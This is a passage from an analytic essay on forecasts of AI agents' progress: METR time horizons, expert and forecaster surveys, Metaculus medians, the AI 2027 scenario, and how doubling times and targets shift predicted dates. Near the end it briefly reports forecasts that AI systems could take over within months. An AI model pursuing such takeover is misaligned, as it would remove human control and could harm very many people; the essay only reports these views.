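If the 80% horizon kept doubling every four months from METR's May figure, it would pass eight hours in about October 2026, several years before the experts' median date. Some experts may expect a slowdown that sharp. Others may have doubted that METR could measure an 80% horizon of eight hours. If an agent had a constant chance of failure per minute, that would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 25 hours, and METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on its tasks at the time. Many panellists may also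 never have compared their two answers.

Portfolio reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. These figures include help from chatbots, so they don't show how much of the assistance would come from agents. They could also leave out the most capable agents, because an agent that finishes a job alone overnight doesn't assist with anyone's working hours.

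In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 under the institute's strict definition, which also limits the system's running costs to five times those of human labour. Assuming AGI arrives, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The experts therefore expect a gap of roughly 20 years between an agent that can reliably do a day's programming and one that beats strong professionals in every office job.

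The ninth wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered the dangers of AI, such as catastrophes and losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. It didn't update the forecasts of agents' horizons.

The questions in Grace's survey that are most relevant to agents are about particular tasks. Researchers surveyed in 2023 thought AI had at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment processing site by 2028, and at least a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular purpose) by then.

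### How the medians have moved

Researchers in Grace's survey have given earlier dates each time. The headline question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio reports that the forecast year for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The forecast wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years.

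LEAP can track the same people's views over time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panellists to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

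Averages of levels are unreliable, but the share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome also rose, from 38% to 53%. But agreement was far from complete. Between the two waves, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) seems to contradict this trend, because its median forecast moved later for almost a year while agents improved quickly.

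| Date | Median forecast for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 |

Most of that delay could have come from the passage of time alone. In August 2025 the combined forecast gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. The January date passed without such a system. Forecasters who had learned nothing else would have had to spread the expired 25% over later dates. Their new median would be the date by which the old forecast reached 62.5% (the expired 25% plus half of the remaining 75%), which was probably in 2028. The actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028. More of the old probability had expired between January and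 June 2026, so progress in the meantime may have kept the median from moving even later.

The criteria are another likely reason, because an agent can get better at programming without getting closer to meeting the question's conditions on Montezuma's Revenge and SAT exams.

Forecasters on Metaculus don't have to give reasons, so neither explanation is certain. Users can attach "key factors" to the question, but these do little to explain the forecasts. In October 2025, an entry about reliable chains of more than 50 agent steps had one vote, while a joke about an AI studying art in Vienna had 22.

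Between July and October 2026, the median moved almost a year earlier. The median for Metaculus' harder question, on the first "general AI", also moved earlier, from February 2033 in June to November 2030. The passing of time can't explain these shifts, so either forecasters changed their minds or people who expected earlier dates had become active. Strong results in mathematics that autumn may have contributed.

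The October forecast for weakly general AI also gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which was already a month past. Presumably some forecasters thought an existing system met the criteria and only the official ruling was missing.

### Which forecasts held up

People have long doubted whether experts can foresee AI progress at all. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presents the first round of Grace's survey, acknowledges that political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolations in a long-term study. It gives two reasons for optimism. Many technologies have progressed regularly over long periods even though individual breakthroughs were unpredictable, and a combination of many people's forecasts is usually better than the forecast of one person picked at random.

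Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and has been on the LEAP panel since August 2025, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He admits that he did too.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
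|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters expected about 3 hours | Reached in April 2026, by Todd's dating |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Most expected 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters expected $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major unsolved problem in mathematics | Researchers' median was about 2054 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 |
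| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most expected none | None so far |

Forecasts of programming and mathematics scores were further off. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems, Todd predicted a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average predictions of experts, superforecasters and the public. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, he predicted 32% for the end of 2026, also higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September.

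The mathematics forecast in the table needs a qualification because nobody has formally validated OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, and is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd thinks validation could take several years. He notes that even if the solution is wrong, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The researchers' date of 2054 would still look far too late in that case.

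LEAP experts answered a similar question in 2025 and were less far off. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the probability at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. The median alone does not show how seriously many experts took an early solution. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

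Todd's results also show a limit of combining forecasts. Averaging cancels out individual errors when some people are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, but it doesn't help much when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as happened with these benchmarks.

Todd thinks company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. He suggests that someone who had expected their six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have done well. That allowance is generous because it lets an event take up to three times as long as predicted. For a five-year prediction, it would cover anything from five to 15 years. Still, the leaders were closer than the panel on several of these measures, and Murphy and colleagues had noted in 2025 that most LEAP forecasts fell far short of the leaders' predictions.

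It is less clear how much the ranking of the groups means. Scores in mathematics and programming tend to rise together, so several wrong forecasts can come from a single mistake about the overall speed of progress. An earlier tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, gave a different result. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel have also revised their views more than the experts, and by spring 2026 they expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner.

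The combined forecast from a survey of 413 people about AI progress in 2025 underestimated the rise in scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench and overestimated the rise in public attention to AI. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project ranked among the top 41 entrants, but the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* acknowledges that they expected too much progress on some benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that the questions were meant to help track a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. The results are therefore limited evidence of how well forecasters predict the use of agents in ordinary firms.

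### How the wording changes the date

Grace's team asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation will be fully automatable. In the 2024 survey, the forecast dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, a gap of 56 years, down from 69 in 2023. The dates should be close together, since a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and the form of the questions may contribute.

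A single headline date from the survey is unreliable because the wording of the question can change the answer by more than half a century. By comparison, eight years of progress in AI moved the forecast for when AI could do every task 19 years earlier. Changes between rounds are easier to interpret because almost all the questions stay the same. The forecast for every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

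Asking about other people's opinions causes a different problem. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress to LEAP panellists and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. It first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected its report after critics pointed out that the two aren't the same. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of colleagues to call it rapid, because the descriptions leave room for interpretation.

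A looser definition of AGI can also move its forecast date from the middle of the century to the present. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% answered that AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much looser definition than LEAP's. The 22.3% is only 23 people, but sampling error alone could hardly explain so large a difference from LEAP's median of 2050.

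The titles of forecasting questions can also change. The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" was once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which readers could easily have taken to mean a much bigger milestone.

### Missing respondents and old answers

Nine in ten of the researchers whom Grace's team invited in 2024 didn't take part. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. Based on that analysis, it expected a rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A low response rate does little harm if the people who decline would have given similar answers to those who respond. The invitations describe the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people with strong views about AI risk.

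Researchers who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond to the 2023 survey, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others. A more balanced sample would probably have given an earlier date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of a bias in the other direction, since people who choose to work in a field may be unusually optimistic about its potential.

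For forecasts about agents, the more serious gap is probably that the survey includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who have published less and less at the venues from which Grace's team takes its names. These researchers see new agents months before anyone else. Inviting more of them would bring in better information, but also more people with a financial interest in fast progress.

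Delay matters even more when agents improve this quickly. The researchers answered in December 2024, when OpenAI had just released o1, which had a 50% time horizon of about 40 minutes. When the results appeared 21 months later, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. The survey is good evidence of what published researchers believed at the end of 2024 and how widely they disagreed, but its date of 2042 is not the profession's reaction to the agents of September 2026, which none of the respondents had seen.

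LEAP's results came out much faster, but new measurements from METR still made part of them out of date before the survey closed. Panellists who answered on 21 April and 10 May could have followed the subject equally closely yet started from horizons that differed by a factor of two. Anyone using such a forecast should therefore check the longest horizon METR had published by the day the panellist answered.

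## Forecasts from trends, scenarios and company leaders

Company leaders and small research groups also forecast what agents will do, and their predicted dates often get more attention than a panel's median forecast. A leader may name a year without explaining it. Some research groups publish every assumption, so readers can change a number and see how much the predicted date changes.

### 2025 as the year of agents

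Other technology executives made predictions similar to Sam Altman's that agents would start work in 2025. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said soon afterwards that ChatGPT would go that year from a "super smart thing" to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, expected an imminent "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport, who quotes all three, thinks they were wrong.

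Weil's prediction is easier to check than Altman's because he gave examples. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and the announcement included an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). But Newport describes the same product spending fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Weil was roughly right that an agent could complete such a task once, but wrong if he meant that people could rely on it.

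According to Newport, the industry expected agents' skill at programming to carry over to other work, but it didn't. Nobody released an equivalent of Claude Code for other jobs. The AI critic Gary Marcus told him that language models would never deliver what the companies had promised, because developers were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools".

The best evidence for the 2025 predictions comes from programming. Claude Code's revenue was running at more than $500 million a year by September 2025. By early February 2026, nine months after its release, the figure was over $2.5 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). This fivefold growth in five months suggests that customers found the tool useful. So agents did join one part of the workforce at about the end of 2025, though this falls well short of Altman's claim that they might "materially change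 the output of companies".

Other company forecasts are for dates that haven't yet passed. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expresses scepticism about this forecast and describes it as the only official AGI forecast by an AI company, as far as its author knew. Altman expects an automated AI researcher by 2028.

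Company leaders have a reason to make exciting predictions because they are raising money, but they also see models that outsiders don't. Todd found their forecasts only slightly too optimistic, and cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the recent progress in mathematics. Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### A start, a doubling time and a target

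A simple trend forecast needs a quantity's current value, its doubling time, and the value at which the milestone is reached.

In April 2026, for example, the longest 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours. If it doubles every four months, and an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours), reaching that level would take log₂(2,000/1.5), or about 10.4, doublings. That is about 42 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about October 2029.

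This example uses the doubling time and target that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, adopted that April. His previous values, a doubling time of 5.5 months and a target of three working years, would give a date of about October 2031. The two changes bring the date forward by two years, about 18 months from the faster doubling and the other six from the lower target.

Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, over a year earlier than the sum gives, probably because his model also lets growth speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Two of the main disagreements about this method are how much growth will speed up and which horizon to use as the target. The target is disputed because nobody has seen an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear which horizon would correspond to one, or whether any finite horizon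 would.

Choosing the doubling time is also hard when a trend has recently changed. Todd writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend. He also hadn't fully appreciated that when a benchmark score doubles steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

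### Coding speed-up and revenue as alternatives

The August update added two ways of forecasting the automated coder that don't use time horizons. It favors the one based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time, using other values mentioned in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

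| Assumption changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, from a METR trial | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Target of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The present uplift matters most, although it is not a prediction. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound because METR thought its trial understated the benefit of AI.

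The doubling time comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic staff reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings, which implies a doubling time of two months. Correcting for a model that was unusually far ahead of the trend gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because two researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

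Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo replies that this wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown. That is right if staff inflate the gain by a constant factor, but their enthusiasm for AI could have grown along with its abilities.

The revenue method predicts when the leading AI company will earn as much as a company with an automated coder plausibly would. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about tenfold a year at the current rate of progress. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon and assume a five- to sevenfold increase each year, so a tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and how much computing a company uses to serve customers.

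Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave almost the same date, which made him a little more confident. He says he guessed the inputs without working out the results first. But he chose them all himself, and the update acknowledges that its authors could have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

His colleagues Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead trusted the model less. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes nobody had found. He had done the same in 2025, when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone and he said 2030. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and reduced it to 60%.

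### What AI 2027 predicted for agents

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI agents take over AI research and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as evidence of his foresight, saying that four years later it read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write *AI 2027*, so the post isn't an independent review.

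The scenario describes the year its authors considered most likely, which was earlier than their medians. For example, someone might give a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and less in each later year. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median is the end of 2029, when the total probability reaches 50%.

AI 2027 predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. The agents would ask users to confirm purchases and would struggle to become popular. More specialised coding agents would begin to transform programming, taking instructions through workplace chat and sometimes saving days of work. They would also be unreliable, and the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

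For late 2025, AI 2027 described a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose new model was "great at helping with AI research". The section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation". By mid-2026 in the scenario, the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and made computing a priority.

### How its authors graded it

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that most of the predictions were on schedule, including those of assistants that few people used and coding agents that companies found worthwhile. It was less impressed by AI's help with research, which was mainly with coding. Some of these predictions were easy to meet, since almost any new product is unreliable and slow to become popular.

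For the numerical predictions, the project compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. If the scenario reaches a milestone in six months but it actually takes eight, progress is at 75% of the predicted pace. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The accuracy of AI 2027's individual predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the predicted pace when compared with a corrected trajectory, and at 66% when compared with the one in the original graph, which contained an error.

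The 65% figure also depends on how the project combined its results. It averaged them within categories first, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing. Averaging the fifteen directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

One category, the speed-up that AI gives to AI software research, did badly. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large this speed-up was in early 2025, so the starting point was lower than they had assumed. A reply from the AI 2027 side, in a discussion on Second Thoughts, attributes the poor grade mostly to that revision, not to slower growth.

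In the scenario, the rapid progress from automated coding to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027. The project thought an even later date, around mid-2028, was more likely because it expected growth in computing and staff to slow.

By August the estimated pace had risen to roughly 70 to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% for his own forecast, which implied an automated coder in mid-2027. Some of the improvement came because the project stopped grading the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Concentrating on current predictions was reasonable, but it means the change from 65% to 80% between the two grades is not a measured acceleration.

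AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. The prediction about China was also wrong, and the forecasters said their biggest error was their prediction of how much the public would care about AI.

Outside assessments of the scenario differ. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, about a month late. Since the scenario was then less than six months old, that is roughly 80 to 85% of the predicted pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a later and more demanding check, argues that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of the research tasks agents can do in real use.

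The scenario's time horizons now look like its hardest prediction to match. A trajectory at its speed would reach an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. To get there from METR's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes in May, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. A trajectory that steepens like this can look accurate in its first year and still turn out wrong in its second.

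### How the dates moved

The forecasters use two milestones beyond the automated coder. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Update | Forecast | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
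| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) | A new model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland); top-expert-dominating AI about 1.5 years earlier than before | Faster doubling of time horizons, and Kokotajlo's lower target after Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier for the automated coder; superhuman AI researcher around the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) or 2030 (Lifland) | Coding uplift, revenue and the new grade for AI 2027 |
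| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all the authors); 35 to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 | METR's review of Anthropic |

The last change is larger than it looks because a superhuman researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. In April Lifland didn't expect even the automated coder until mid-2030.

In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had moved the dates in the other direction, putting full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. Newspapers covered this as a retreat. tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian article based on the *Guardian*'s report, said the forecasters had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in about 2034. Kokotajlo replied that their forecasts had already been later than 2027 and had since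 moved only a little later. Headlines that treated 2027 as the original forecast exaggerated the retreat. Treating it that way would also make the forecasters' return to 2027 in November look neater than it was.

All the dates since August assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters admitted that they hadn't made this clear before, and that some of them had assumed it while the project's documents implied otherwise. Suppose someone gives a superhuman researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 on this assumption, but sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. Their real-world forecast is then 45%. The difference matters because OpenAI paused training more than once in the past year.

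### The forecast of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. Under Kokotajlo's forecasting model, the most aggressive of the group's, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

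Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is harder than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power, and more productive researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
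| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The full AI Futures Model, made to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the last row, the forecasters ran their model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of those runs reached a superhuman researcher by February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the halfway date moved later, because the remaining runs had slower growth.

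Filtering the runs is a sensible way to use a new measurement, but here it kept only a small and unusual set. When a result has less than a 4% chance, the model may have a flaw that no choice of inputs would fix, or the measurement may be too high. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times implies a speedup from AI alone of 1.24 to 2.6 times. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made errors.

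Several of the six methods also use figures from Anthropic, including its staff's estimates of their own productivity and its ratings of how much work Claude leads, so the six aren't independent evidence. Davidson's model assumes AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, which is much of what sceptics dispute.

OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, on a measure similar to METR's main one, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). It still found AI assistance valuable, and many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth a day. Anthropic's greater acceleration could mean that it is ahead of OpenAI in using AI for research, or it could have other causes that METR underestimated.

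Evidence about research taste conflicts too. In August Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Models did much worse when METR had them design evaluations, a task no program can score. A forecaster who thinks tasks like this are closer to real research has less reason to extend the trend on checkable tasks to 2027.

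### Who changed their mind

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that Lifland's own median for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

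Mowshowitz also thought people should have changed their minds earlier. He notes that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. On this view, the report mainly persuaded people who hadn't believed the companies.

Ajeya Cotra found her January forecasts too conservative after Claude Opus 4.6, and she went further in November. Based on her METR colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought Anthropic had already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, though she also called for far more and better evidence.

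Speaking for himself in talks in November, OpenAI board member Paul Christiano said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. According to thezvi, he thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. His forecast of danger can't be compared directly with a date for an automated coder, because a highly capable agent might never cause a disaster and people could misuse a less capable one.

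Mother Jones describes such early dates as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the greatest risks to be a few years away. It also notes that this community is small and that Cotra and Christiano are married. When people who read the same reports and discuss them with each other move in the same direction, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

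Andrej Karpathy expected much slower progress. In October 2025 he said that the industry had made "overpredictions" and that the period was better described as the "Decade of the Agent". Asked about the bottlenecks, he answered, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025). FutureSearch had helped produce the original forecasts for AI 2027 but dissented, expecting superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

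The success of coding agents since then counts against the slowest forecasts for programming, but it doesn't refute Karpathy's, which was about agents that one could hire like an employee. His forecast of about ten years also allows for much progress in the first year, so it will be hard to tell for some time whether he was too cautious.

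## Why forecasts about agents differ

Two forecasters can accept the same measurements, use the same method and still predict dates years apart. The trend method from the previous section requires a starting value, a doubling time and a target. Suppose the target is a task that takes a skilled person one working month, or about 167 hours.

### One method, six dates

Forecasters can start from at least three values. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's newest 50% time horizon, for models such as GPT-6 Astra, is about a working week, or 40 hours. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, published in May, was 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam estimated from OpenAI's records that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes.

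Forecasters can also choose between doubling times. METR's November estimate was 3.6 months, while its whole series from 2019 to January 2026 gave 196 days, or about 6.4 months.

Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings (log₂ 626). That is about 2.8 years if each doubling takes 3.6 months and 5.0 years if each takes 196 days. The table gives the dates for all six combinations, counted from the month of each starting value.

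| Starting value | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tests, 50% success, November 2026) | 2.1 | July 2027 | December 2027 |
| 3.1 hours (METR's tests, 80% success, May 2026) | 5.8 | January 2028 | June 2029 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's own work, 80% success, October 2026) | 9.3 | July 2029 | October 2031 |

The earliest and latest dates are more than four years apart. The choice of doubling time also matters more when the starting point is further from the target. It moves the date by about six months for a forecaster who starts from 40 hours, and by more than two years for one who starts from 16 minutes.

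The next table shows how much some single changes to the question would delay the date.

| Change | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% | 2.4 | 9 months | 15 months |
| A working year instead of a working month | 3.6 | 13 months | 23 months |
| OpenAI's research tasks instead of METR's tests, both at 50% success | 4.0 | 14 months | 26 months |
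| Visual computer use instead of software | 5.3 to 6.6 | 19 to 24 months | 34 to 43 months |

The first row compares Mythos Preview's two horizons, using 16 hours for the 50% horizon, so the true difference could be larger. The third row is based on an assumed 50% horizon of about two and a half hours for agents at OpenAI. OpenAI reported in November that these agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

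### The task and the success rate

Two people who forecast when agents will "do a month's work" may have different kinds of work in mind. METR counts only work that can't easily be split up. On its page about time horizons, METR explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. A month of answering customers' emails is likewise many short tasks, and an agent that handled each one well could do the month's work years before the dates in the first table. But a month spent debugging a complex system is one long task, because each fix reveals a new problem.

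Forecasters also disagree about whether a trend in software applies to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to tasks such as self-driving and using a computer, though with less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If METR is right, agents will become capable of other kinds of work later than software, but will improve at a similar pace.

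In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises the care with which METR assembled its problems but considers it a mistake to rate their difficulty by how long they take a person. He ridicules the prediction that AI would soon manage most messy tasks of over an hour, alluding to models' trouble circling the letter r in "strawberry". His objection to the measure has become weaker for programming, where human working time predicts agents' success fairly well, but it is still good for work such as understanding videos, where METR found only a weak relationship between the two.

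Someone who can easily discard failed attempts may reasonably forecast with the 50% horizon, but leaving an agent alone with customers requires at least the 80% horizon. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, so a stricter standard would delay the forecast date without making the milestone unreachable.

### How much of the past to extend

The main argument for the 196-day doubling time is that one unusual burst of progress affects a long series less, and the growth since 2024 may have been such a burst. In that period, developers greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing. Once it takes up a large share, they can't keep increasing it much faster than their total computing. Toby Ord has attributed much of the recent progress to letting models compute for longer on each task, which makes every further gain more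 expensive. Both explanations suggest that growth will eventually slow.

On the other side, fast growth has lasted for almost three years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, mentioned a faster trend since 2024 only as a possibility, but later data have supported it. A forecaster now needs a specific reason to expect a return to the old rate, and the best one is probably the cost of computing.

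### Tests or real use

Naam makes the strongest case for starting from real use, where requests are often unclear and tools faulty. Success also varied widely by type of work in OpenAI's November figures. Agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

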